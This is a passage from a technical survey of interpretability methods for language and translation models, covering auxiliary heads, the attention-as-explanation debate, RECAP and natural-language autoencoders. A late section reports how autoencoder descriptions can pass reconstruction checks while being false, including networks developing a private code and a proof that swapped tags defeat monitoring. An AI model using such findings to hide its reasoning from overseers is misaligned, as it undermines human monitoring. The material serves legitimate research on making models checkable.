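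The higher scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they look, because training rewarded the model for passing the test. A model could pass by reacting to any abnormal pattern of weights, even if the most heavily weighted word wasn't the reason for its choice. Training only with shuffled weights raised the share of Czech-English function words that changed under equal weights from 48% to 97%, which weakens this objection somewhat because that training didn't use equal weights. But the two alterations are similar, so edits to the source sentence would be a more independent test.

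Penalising attention that was spread over many words made the weights much more concentrated, which gives a clearer picture, but 33% of function words still changed in both language pairs, almost the same share as before.

### Which context words are enough

A tester can also check whether the words an explanation picks out are enough to predict the model's next word. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*. For each word the translation model chose, they took the highest-ranked source word and the highest-ranked prefix word, then trained a new, smaller model to predict the chosen word from these two alone.

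They measured the new model's success as perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means that it was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among five equally likely words. For comparison, they also gave the two words to the original translator and masked the rest. On a German-English Transformer the perplexities were:

| How the method ranks words | Original translator | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference: how much the word's removal lowers the probability | 54.3 | 5.5 |
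| Gradient norm: how sensitive the probability is to small changes in the word's vector | 193.4 | 10.7 |
| Attention | 196.9 | 13.8 |
| Weighted gradient: the same sensitivity multiplied by the word's vector | 13,400 | 119.5 |

The original translator did badly because it had never been given only two words as input. The new models avoid this problem and gave the same ranking of methods in all six datasets, with prediction difference first. It is the only one of the four methods that removes a word and measures the effect, with the prefix fixed.

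Label leakage is possible here too, because each method ranks the words after the translator has made its choice.

The choice of prefix also affected the scores. Li and colleagues trained the new models on prefixes from human translations. When they tested prediction difference, perplexity was 5.5 with human prefixes and 4.7 with the translator's own. It rose to 23.3 when the new model had to predict the human's next word, which measures agreement with the human rather than the translator.

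Earlier work often judged explanations by whether they matched how people had aligned words in the source with words in the translation. This leaves out translated words with no counterpart in the source, such as "as a result of" in one translation from Chinese. Such words made up 4.7% to 9.2% of the output in three test sets. On one of the three, attention also scored higher than gradient norm when judged by the alignments, but lower when judged by the new models.

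Vafa and colleagues looked for the smallest set of context tokens that is enough for the model to predict the same token:

minimise |S| subject to: the most probable next token given S is yₜ

S can include tokens from both the source and the prefix. Checking every set would take too long, so the algorithm starts with an empty set and keeps adding the token that most raises the probability of yₜ, until yₜ becomes the most probable token. On 40 language-model examples where exhaustive search could find the smallest set, the algorithm's sets were about 1.2 times as large as the smallest ones.

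The model also has to make sensible predictions from incomplete text, but GPT-2 predicted another "the" when given only the word "the" at a later position in a sentence. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their models on texts with randomly missing words. This fixed the problem without hurting performance on complete text, but the explanation then applies to the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

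For translation, they joined pairs of unrelated German sentences, joined their English translations in the same way, and counted how often an explanation for one sentence included tokens from the other. Their explanations contained 0.12 unrelated source tokens on average, compared with 0.40 for gradient norms, the next best method. Gradient norms did slightly better on the share of explanations with at least one unrelated source token, at 6% compared with 9%. The test assumes that the translator ignores the unrelated sentence, so if the translator does use it, an explanation that correctly includes its tokens is counted as a mistake.

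A sufficient set can also leave out the original cause. "Machen" alone may be enough to predict "Sie", and the smallest set would then omit the formality tag, even though the tag is why the translator wrote "Machen". Omitting the tag is correct when the prefix is fixed, but it misleads someone who wants to know why the whole sentence is polite.

### Helping a student reproduce a teacher's translation

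More recent work judges explanations by how much they help another translation model. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods. Each method used a trained "teacher" model to produce a map, which is a grid with a score for every pair of source and target tokens. The researchers then trained a "student" model from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs, using the maps to adjust the attention in its encoder. In the test, the student had to translate a new source sentence, given the sentence and its map.

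In one version, the student had to match a human translation. In the other, it had to match the teacher's own output, which they treat as a test of faithfulness. These are BLEU scores for German-English, with the map's scores multiplied into the student's attention:

| Map | Matching the human | Matching the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 54.6 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 75.4 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 74.2 |
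| Layer Gradient × Activation | 37.7 | 70.0 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 59.7 |

Value Zeroing blanks the content a token passes on through attention and measures how much other tokens' vectors change. The last two methods use gradients. Random maps lowered the score for matching the human to 23.0, so an arbitrary grid doesn't help.

The gains are large partly because the maps contain information about the answer. The methods use the target sentence to calculate each map, which has one column for every target token, so the map can reveal something about the length and word order of the translation the student is supposed to produce. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is idealised and use the scores only to compare methods.

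Even as a comparison, the test seems to measure usefulness more than faithfulness. The clearest evidence is in the team's own earlier study. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, also trained students with maps that simply marked where a source token and a target token had the same part of speech, such as two nouns. The BLEU scores for matching human translations were:

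| Language pair | No map | Attention | Value Zeroing | Same part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-English | 28.79 | 40.00 | 39.95 | 43.46 |
| Spanish-Italian | 29.05 | 36.74 | 38.40 | 40.57 |
| German-English | 16.85 | 22.41 | 23.69 | 21.05 |
| English-Danish | 13.93 | 38.67 | 26.35 | 21.94 |

The part-of-speech maps contain no information about how the teacher works, yet they helped most in two of the four language pairs. The comparison slightly favors them because they could mark several connections per row, while the other maps marked only one. Still, a map can clearly do well on this test without explaining the teacher at all.

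Matching the teacher's output is a better target than matching a human's, but a map that encoded the teacher's translation could still let a student copy it perfectly without showing what any word depended on. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes the more demanding standard that an explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. In translation, the student would have to predict how the teacher's output changes when someone edits the source.

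The 2026 study also trained a separate network to rebuild the maps from pairs of source and target sentences. A method's maps helped the student more when this network was better at recovering the method's three highest-scoring source tokens for each target token, with correlations of about 0.88 to 0.97. The ranking may therefore depend largely on how easily a Transformer can reproduce each method's maps, rather than on how faithful they are.

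Quality scores can also fail to show what a model relied on, because information can influence a translation without improving it. In *Please Translate Again* (2025), language models wrote a breakdown of the source text before translating it. The breakdown clearly influenced the translation but did little to improve its quality.

When Nourbakhsh and colleagues put the maps into the attention that connects the student's decoder to the source, most of the maps made the translations worse. Replacing this attention with the teacher's lowered the German-English score from 25.8 to 15.7. They suspect that the target prefix was again the problem, because a fixed map stops matching the output as soon as the student writes a different word from the one the map was made for.

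### A procedure for an auxiliary head

A literature search found no study that trains a head to recover source features at each decoding step and then checks whether those features explain the output. The nearest was *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021), in which a decoder turns commands into sequences of actions and also predicts two additional sequences. The aim was to handle new combinations of commands, not to explain the actions. The decoder takes its earlier additional predictions as input, so changing one of them could test whether it affects the next action. An ordinary auxiliary head's predictions are not fed back into the decoder, so changing them would not affect the output.

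The translation studies suggest how to run the missing check. A tester could take a trained model with an auxiliary head, keep both frozen, and do the following:

1. Run the model normally and save its output. At every step, record which source features the head recovers from the hidden state that produces the next token.
2. Change one feature in the source but keep the original prefix. Check whether the head now recovers the new value.
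3. In the same run, measure how much the probability of each original token changes, and whether a different token becomes the most probable.
4. Let the model write a new output from the changed source, and compare the property of interest.
5. Restore the original source and prefix, change the feature only in the hidden state, and measure the next token again.

Suppose the model, summarising a basketball game, writes "Russell Westbrook scored 50 points" and later "his 50-point night". The head recovers "50 points" from the table at both places. The tester changes the 50 to 32.

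With the prefix fixed, the first number should change to 32 if the model read it from the table. The second may stay at 50, because the prefix still contains "scored 50 points" and the model may repeat it. When the model writes a new summary, both numbers become 32. The table entry is then a direct reason for the first number and only an indirect reason for the second.

| Prefix fixed | New output | Likely role of the feature |
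|---|---|---|
| Token changes | Token changes | It affects the token directly |
| Token stays | Token changes | It affects the token through earlier words |
| Token changes | Token stays | It has a direct effect, but different earlier words offset it |
| Token stays | Token stays | This edit shows no effect |

The second step of the procedure matters because the head may also read the prefix. After the model has written "scored 50 points", the head could recover the 50 from the summary rather than the table. If it still predicts 50 after the table is changed to 32, it is reading the summary, and its prediction isn't evidence that information from the source is still present. *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend* (2021) splits hidden states into a part that depends on the input and a part that depends on the position in the sequence. A tester could use this split to check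 which part the head relies on.

The results for fixed and free prefixes need separate scores. Suppose the head recovers a player's points at 100 places where the summary states them. Changing the table changes 60 of these numbers when the prefix is fixed and 95 when the model writes a new summary. The head's prediction therefore correctly explains the individual choice 60% of the time and the finished summary 95% of the time. A developer correcting a wrong number needs the first score, because in the other 40 cases the mistake may have entered the text earlier. A reader who wants to know where the number came from may care only about the second score.

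If the fifth step has no effect, the tester should repeat the edit at other positions, because a Transformer's decoder may still retrieve the feature from the encoder or from its own earlier vectors.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a useful definition of a faithful explanation, which is one that predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, on a model whose training prepared it for inputs or states altered in that way. Changing 50 to 32 should usually meet the second condition, since both are ordinary scores. Masking the number would meet it only if the model had seen masked records in training. If the model needs fine-tuning to handle masked records, as Vafa's did, the developer should do it before training the head, so that the head and the test apply to the same model.

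Function words and content words should also have separate scores. With the rates from the 2019 attention study, the explanation for a text with more function words would seem less faithful even if the model treated each kind of word the same way in every text. A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. In *ICE* (2026), faithfulness scores for several language models ranged from 12.0% to 82.7% across languages and ways of editing the input, and no model was best in every language.

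## Experiments that train hidden states to stay readable

Most auxiliary heads were built to improve a model's outputs, but two experiments trained networks to keep their input readable in their hidden states so that people could explain or check the networks. Neither experiment used a translation model. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, trained text classifiers to keep more information about each word in the hidden state at that word's position. RECAP, the method in Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), adds heads to a language model to keep chosen words readable.

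### The dispute over attention as explanation

Tutek and Šnajder responded to a dispute about classifiers that combine a recurrent network with attention. The network reads a text in both directions and computes a hidden state hₜ for each word. Attention gives each state a weight αₜ, and the classifier computes its answer from the weighted sum. The dispute was over whether the word with the largest weight can be treated as the reason for the answer.

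In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against treating attention weights as an explanation of a model's answer. They reasoned that if attention explained the answer, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different answers.

They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the average rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

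Jain and Wallace then kept a trained classifier and changed only its attention weights. In a film review containing the words "what a waste of time", the classifier attended strongly to "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They found other attention weights that favoured "was" and left the probability at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the probability by a median of 0.006.

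Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but disputed the rest. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text and inserted them into the classifier, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. The classifier also reduces the states of all the tokens in a review to a single number, and an average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so many different weightings can give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention offers one explanation, which doesn't have to be the only one.

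They also checked whether the classifiers needed attention by training new ones with equal weights on every word. On news articles, F1 (a score that combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier) was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones, so altering the weights on that task is a poor test of attention. Learned weights helped more with spotting patients with diabetes from hospital records, where F1 was 0.775, compared with 0.706 for equal weights.

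In another test, they gave fixed weights to a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. On IMDb it scored 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with weights from the recurrent classifier. They also trained an adversary, a second recurrent classifier that had to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. With the adversary's weights, the simpler model scored only 0.700 on IMDb, but on records of patients with anemia it did as well as with the original weights.

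The two papers' findings are compatible. Learned weights can contain information about which words matter for a task, as the simpler model's scores suggest, even though the classifier's answer often doesn't depend on those exact weights. The dispute may be partly specific to classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method didn't produce different attention weights on those tasks.

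Doubts about attention also extend to language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word. The share of attention on that word was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it didn't. The paper treats attention as a sign of where the model routes information, which doesn't directly show whether the model uses that information.

### Why the weights can mislead

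The weight αₜ applies to the hidden state hₜ, not to the word itself. A recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into every state, so a large weight on the state at "was" may reflect information from "waste".

Tutek and Šnajder show why shuffling the weights then has little effect. Let w and b be the parameters of the classifier's last layer. Because the weights add up to one, the classifier's score is

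w·(α₁h₁ + … + α_T h_T) + b = α₁(w·h₁ + b) + … + α_T(w·h_T + b)

where T is the number of words. So each state has a score of its own, and attention takes a weighted average of these scores. Suppose the text is "what a waste", the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and a negative score means a negative review (the numbers are invented). If the three states score 0, 0 and −4, the average is −3.2, and the probability of a positive review is 4%. Moving the largest weight from "waste" to "what" changes the average to −0.4 and the probability to 40%. But if the network has spread the bad news to every position, all three states score −4, and no set of weights can change the answer.

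They attribute this to the training objective. A classifier is rewarded only for the right label, so nothing in training pushes the network to keep information about the word "what" in the hidden state at that word's position. This explanation fits Jain and Wallace's better results with the layer that processed each word separately, since that layer can't mix information between words.

### Keeping each word in its own state

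One remedy is a tying loss, which penalises the distance between each hidden state and the embedding eₜ, the vector that represents the word when it enters the network:

L_tying = (δ/T) × (‖h₁ − e₁‖² + … + ‖h_T − e_T‖²)

The number δ sets the strength of the penalty. This loss has no learned head that could adapt to an awkward encoding, because the state itself has to resemble the word. If the loss reached zero, every state would equal its word's embedding and carry no information about context, so training has to balance this loss against the classification loss.

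The other remedy is a masked-word objective. During training, the network also receives a copy of the text with about 15% of the words selected for masking, and must predict each selected word from the hidden state at its position. The prediction layer reuses the word embeddings, which stay frozen, so the network can't lower this loss by changing the layer instead of the states. Tutek and Šnajder took the idea from earlier evidence that this objective makes Transformers retain more information about their input. It is less direct than tying, because to predict a masked word, a state must mix in information from neighbouring words, and this kind of mixing makes attention misleading.

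For comparison, they also attached the embedding to each hidden state. This guarantees that the word is readable there, but the classifier need not use the attached part.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Tutek and Šnajder trained classifiers with each method on six datasets, then altered the weights. If attention matters more to the answer, shuffling it should do more damage. The table shows how many points F1 fell, on a scale of 0 to 100, when they shuffled the weights of classifiers with additive attention, the type in early translation models:

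| Dataset | Ordinary training | Embedding attached | Tying loss | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| Whole film reviews (IMDb) | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| News articles | 3.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| Newsgroup posts | 14.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| Anemia records | 22.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

With the weights unchanged, tying lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points, and the masked-word objective lowered it by at most 2.7. The sixth dataset, the diabetes records, was uninformative because any change to the weights reduced F1 to zero. In those records, a few words reveal the diagnosis almost by themselves.

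Tying also increased the damage from shuffling on all five datasets when the classifiers used dot-product attention, a different way of calculating the weights. The masked-word objective had less consistent effects. With dot-product attention, it slightly reduced the damage on both film-review datasets compared with ordinary training, from 22.9 points to 18.5 on IMDb.

Some of these drops in score are hard to interpret. When every word was given equal weight, the F1 of the IMDb classifier with tying fell to 30.9, below the roughly 50 expected from random guessing. The classifier was probably labelling most reviews negative, since equal weights dilute the few informative words among many neutral ones. Such a drop shows that the weights affect the answer, but not that they were on the right words.

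Attaching the embeddings gave the most interesting result for anyone who wants to use an auxiliary head. It made every word readable, yet on four of the five datasets in the table the classifier remained about as insensitive to its weights as before. Tutek and Šnajder also estimated mutual information, which measures how much the hidden states reveal about the embeddings. For frequent words in SST, it was 2.32 after ordinary training, 3.66 with masked words and 4.87 with tying. It was highest, at 5.06, when they added the embedding to the state, which they say performed much like attaching it. Making words readable was therefore not enough to make the classifier sensitive to its weights. Tying seems to work because it also limits what else the state can contain.

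The scores of individual states support this. Tutek and Šnajder applied the classifier's last layer to each hidden state separately, using texts that the classifier labelled correctly. On news articles, the average state gave the predicted label a probability of 0.887 after ordinary training, so most states would have produced that label on their own. Tying reduced the average to 0.615, and the masked-word objective reduced it to 0.695. A neutral state would score 0.5.

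They also repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with a trained adversary, which minimises

L = TVD(its predictions, the original predictions) − λ × JSD(its weights, the original weights)

TVD and JSD both measure how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets how strongly the adversary is pushed to move its attention. When the original classifier had trained on masked words, the adversary generally lost more accuracy in imitating it when it moved its attention. Tutek and Šnajder conclude little from this, because an adversary trained to copy another classifier's mistakes will probably learn similar patterns and similar attention. Also, without knowing which explanations are reasonable, nobody can tell whether different attention weights are misleading or just another good explanation.

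The method may work less well in deeper networks. In preliminary tests on IMDb, shuffling the weights lowered the scores of ordinary classifiers by 13.4 points with one recurrent layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. With tying, the drops were 43.3, 41.1 and 21.3 points. Deeper networks seem to mix information from different words more thoroughly, and most current models are far deeper than these.

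### Faithfulness by human judgment

Tutek and Šnajder call attention faithful if it puts most of its weight on the words a human reader would consider relevant to the task. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, this is closer to plausibility. In one of Tutek and Šnajder's examples, all their classifiers judged a film review to be negative only because it contained the word "difficult". A reader might consider that word irrelevant, but an explanation that pointed to it would be faithful and would reveal the classifiers' mistake.

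The definition doesn't affect the results with altered weights, since Tutek and Šnajder used no human labels for relevant words. Those results show that the answer depends more on the weights. The results are also more independent than the scores of Moradi and colleagues, who trained translation models directly on the test of altered attention. To show that the highlighted words mattered, Tutek and Šnajder would also have had to change those words in the text and check whether the answer changed.

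### Training a language model with RECAP

RECAP stands for "Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors". Dingeto applied it to Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, and continued the model's training on 500 million tokens with linear heads attached to the hidden states of layer 6. The heads predict which of K chosen content words appeared in the last 64 tokens, and which word stood eight tokens back. The loss has the same form as for the translator with the formality tag, with w in place of λ:

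L = L_LM(θ) + w × L_heads(h(θ), y)

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, θ stands for the model's parameters, and y for the true features.

The heads and the model adapt to each other during training, so Dingeto measured readability only with new linear probes, fitted to the finished model and tested on separate text. Probes fitted earlier can stop working because hidden states shift as a model learns. In one set of tests, probe accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still there, since a simple remapping of the states restored the accuracy.

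The probes' score is the AUC. For a given word, this is the chance that the probe rates a random position where the word is present above a random position where it is absent, so guessing gives 0.5. The cost is the increase in the next-token loss, measured in nats:

| Training | Cost (nats) | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|
| Without heads | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 words, simple loss, w = 1 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
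| 64 words, simple loss, w = 1 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 words, balanced loss, w = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 words, balanced loss, w = 1 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

An increase in loss of 0.010 nats raises the model's perplexity by about 1%, while an increase of 0.20 nats raises it by about 22%. The smaller increase is an average over three pairs of runs, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.015 to 0.034, so it may be zero. Trying to keep 512 words readable in a hidden state with 768 dimensions clearly raised the loss. The heads made only the chosen words more readable than in the model trained without heads.

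The table leaves out a failure that shows why fresh probes are necessary, since the heads' training loss alone would not have revealed it. With 512 words and the simple loss, the heads reached a low loss but made nothing readable to a new probe. Most of these words are rare, so a head can get a low loss by always predicting "absent". If a word is present 1% of the time, a head that always gives it a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. Always giving 0.01 lowers the loss to 0.06, though the head still can't distinguish when the word is present from when it is absent. Dingeto fixed this by giving more weight to the cases where the word is present, so that always predicting "absent" no longer gave a low loss.

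The readability also faded when training continued without the heads. For the 64 chosen words, the AUC fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps and to 0.80 after 2,000. At that point, the model that never had heads scored 0.78. Applying the heads' loss at every tenth step preserved much of the readability. An explanation tested on one version of a model therefore may no longer hold after further fine-tuning.

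### Readable content that barely affects behaviour

The most important limit of RECAP, which Dingeto states, is that it can show what a hidden state stores but not what the model uses. Patching the hidden state that the heads read changed the model's behaviour by only about 0.003.

This is close to the missing check on auxiliary heads. It suggests that the recovered words would have explained almost nothing about why the model wrote its next token.

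The result calls for caution because the paper mentions the figure only when discussing limitations, without giving a unit or describing the procedure. It doesn't specify whether the figure comes from Pythia or from the smaller models that Dingeto trained on artificial stories, or which part of the hidden state the patch replaced. The model might also have used copies of the same words at other positions or layers.

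However, the loss of readability without the heads supports the same conclusion. If the extra information had helped much with predicting the next token, ordinary training should have preserved it, but almost all of it disappeared.

### Describing a hidden state in words

Dingeto designed RECAP in response to a problem with natural-language autoencoders, which turn a hidden state into a description in ordinary English rather than a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced these autoencoders at the AI company Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

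It uses two adapted copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state h and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The score is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average hidden state, so perfect reconstruction scores 1. The method scored 0.6 to 0.8 on three of Anthropic's Claude models. In *natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account for general readers, Anthropic says it considers a description good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, because nobody can directly check what the hidden state encodes.

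Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this objective does not require the description to be readable or true. They first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalise the verbalizer for straying too far from that style, which keeps the text in normal English. The descriptions still often contain false details. One claimed that a text about Korean historical records mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a Korean chronicle that the text never named. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

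They also tested whether the reconstructor could detect false claims. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check any single claim reliably. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming conclusions by other means.

Dingeto audited individual claims in a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For each of 1,517 specific claims, another model replaced the claim with a false alternative and left the rest of the description unchanged. Dingeto then measured the fall in the reconstruction score:

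Δ = score(original description) − score(description with one claim changed)

The scale runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect reconstruction), and the original descriptions averaged 0.84. Only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10.

The figure of about 2% is a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a separate check, a similar method found a topic that Dingeto knew to be in the hidden state only 28% of the time. The score gave no detectable support to most of the claims, but this doesn't show that they were false.

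The score seems to depend on the general subject instead. It stayed at 0.75 when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions but fell to 0.04 when he hid the content words. Probes recovered specific facts from the hidden state only about a third as accurately as the general subject, so the hidden state probably lacked much of the detail missing from the descriptions.

Using artificial stories whose true content was known, Dingeto found that false descriptions could also pass the test. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description put her at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score, so the reconstructor was relying on the false words. The two networks had apparently developed a private code in which these words meant something else. With a separately trained reconstructor, most of this dependence disappeared. Such codes appeared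 in all five ordinary runs.

When Dingeto trained the story models with RECAP, the codes disappeared, and the descriptions reported the chosen features correctly almost every time. The improvement was smaller on Pythia, where the share of words that the descriptions correctly placed in the text rose from 6% to 44%. A fresh probe was more reliable. When it found the same share of the words, about 80% of its positive answers were correct. So a fluent description of a hidden state can be less trustworthy than a simple probe, even when the state holds the right information.

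### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction would fall short as a test of explanation even if the descriptions were more accurate. They imagine a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the state. The second part is about what the state does, and it raises the score only if it brings the reconstruction closer to the original. Replacing it with a false claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class might hardly change the score.

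*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a related point, that the reconstruction score can't guarantee that a reader learns the truth. If the verbalizer swaps "polite" and "informal" in every description and the reconstructor learns to swap them back, every reconstruction stays the same, but a person who reads the descriptions normally will be wrong about each tag.

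Denamganaï also tested what readers can learn from the descriptions in practice. A language model read a description of a hidden state and had to pick the true account of a conversation from among similar false ones. On a scale where 0% is the score with a description of the wrong conversation and 100% is a perfect score, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. When given the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation a hidden state came from.

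Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions gave the model's reasons for its answers. Some multiple-choice questions contained a hint, and running the model again without the hint showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect from the hidden state whether it had, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. The probe had to predict whether the hint made a difference, unlike a head that predicts whether a hint is present.

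Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. After the first 100 of 500 training rounds, their autoencoder got no better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that the hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe results suggest that at least some models store such information, though the models and questions were different.

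Bazzani and Mossing also found that in later training, the reconstruction score kept rising while the descriptions became less informative about how the model solved maths problems and when a book was written. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate about the text. This method helps with claims that someone can check against the input, but it doesn't test claims about what a hidden state does.

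For those claims, Šekrst and Geld propose a test in which a tester changes one claim in the description and rebuilds the hidden state from both the original and edited descriptions. If the two reconstructions are the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If they differ, the tester adds the difference to the model's real hidden state and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

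Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already used this method on Claude Opus 4.6. The model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its hidden state at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". They changed the references to rabbits into references to mice and added the resulting difference in the reconstruction to the hidden state. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". Replacing the whole hidden state with the edited reconstruction did not have this effect on Opus 4.6. It did consistently produce "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they had trained the autoencoder on a layer already known to be involved in planning the rhyme.

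## Explanations beside the output and explanations the output must pass through

A translator with an auxiliary head computes both the recovered feature and the next word from the same hidden state. Neither depends on the other, so a developer needs interventions to find out whether they are related, and in RECAP they seem to have been barely related. The developer could instead build the translator to predict the feature first and then choose the word from that prediction alone.

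### What each design guarantees

Let h be the hidden state, r the function that predicts the feature, and g the function that chooses the word. In the parallel design,

explanation = r(h)  and  output = g(h)

In the bottleneck design, another function, f, computes the output from the prediction:

explanation = r(h)  and  output = f(r(h))

The invented translator that chooses its pronoun from the word "Sir" has the parallel design. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) notes that editing the predicted feature in such models doesn't affect the output.

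Now suppose the translator has a bottleneck, so it must choose between "du" and "Sie" using only its prediction of "polite" or "informal". The word "Sir" can then affect the pronoun only by changing that prediction. If the translator predicts the tag correctly, the pronoun follows the tag in all 1,000 example sentences, and the explanation "'Sie', because the model predicted 'polite'" is true by construction.

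If the translator predicts every tag correctly, it gets 50 pronouns wrong, because the German pronoun in the training data is polite exactly when the English contains "Sir", and this disagrees with the tag in 50 sentences. If training gives more weight to the German than to the tag, the translator can avoid these errors by predicting "polite" exactly when the English contains "Sir". Every pronoun is then right, but 50 of the predicted tags are wrong. The prediction still determines the pronoun, but "polite" now means only that the English contains "Sir". So a bottleneck guarantees that the predicted feature determines the output, but not that the feature's name describes what the model detected in the input.

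### Answers and explanations from one T5 model

The argument for the parallel design is that a network with limited capacity should reuse what it has already computed about the input, so an output and an explanation from the same layers are likely to be related. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested this in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. They trained T5-Base to write an answer followed by a short explanation. One dataset was about whether one sentence follows from another, and two contained commonsense questions with three or five options. For example, one question was what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion".

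Their test of robustness equivalence checks whether the answer and the explanation break down at the same level of noise. They added random noise to the vectors of the input words and counted how many answers changed. They scored the explanations by how much these helped separately trained models find the right answer:

quality = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone

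On the three-option questions, answers and explanations were both stable up to a noise variance of 15. Accuracy fell most between 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. In the hamburger example, the model still wrote "have fun" and a sensible explanation at 15, but it wrote only fragments at 20. The other datasets gave similar results.

This is weak evidence that the explanation is tied to the answer. Noise that stops a model from writing sentences would ruin any two outputs that depend on the same encoder, even unrelated ones. The quality score was also negative without noise, at −0.9 to −6.2 percentage points, partly because an explanation of a wrong answer steers the second model towards that answer.

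The feature importance agreement test is more demanding. Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to find which input words mattered most to the answer and which mattered most to the explanation. They masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of these words in the training and test data and retrained the model. On all three datasets, masking the words that mattered to the answer harmed the explanations more than masking random words did. Masking the words that mattered to the explanation also harmed the answers more than random masking did, though less than masking the words that mattered to the answer.

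The "Sir" translator would fail this test because its pronoun depends on "Sir" and its head depends on the tag. But a translator that stores two copies of the tag, one for the head and one for the pronoun, would pass. Wiegreffe and colleagues call such an association necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, noting that a large model could learn to answer and to explain equally well without relying on shared information.

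Another problem is that T5 writes the answer first, so the decoder has the answer in its target prefix when it writes the explanation. The model could produce an answer for any reason and then write an explanation that fits it. Input words that affect the answer would then affect the explanation too, and the model would pass both tests. If a head instead uses the state from just before the model writes a word, that word isn't in the prefix yet, although the state may already determine it.

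### Shared attention heads

Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for shared computation in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*. Their networks classify a picture from a summary vector and, in parallel, give each patch of the picture a score for its contribution to the class. Each layer contains several attention heads, units that each compute their own attention weights. For every attention head, they estimated how much the classification loss would change without its output:

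effect = average of |the head's output × the gradient of the loss|

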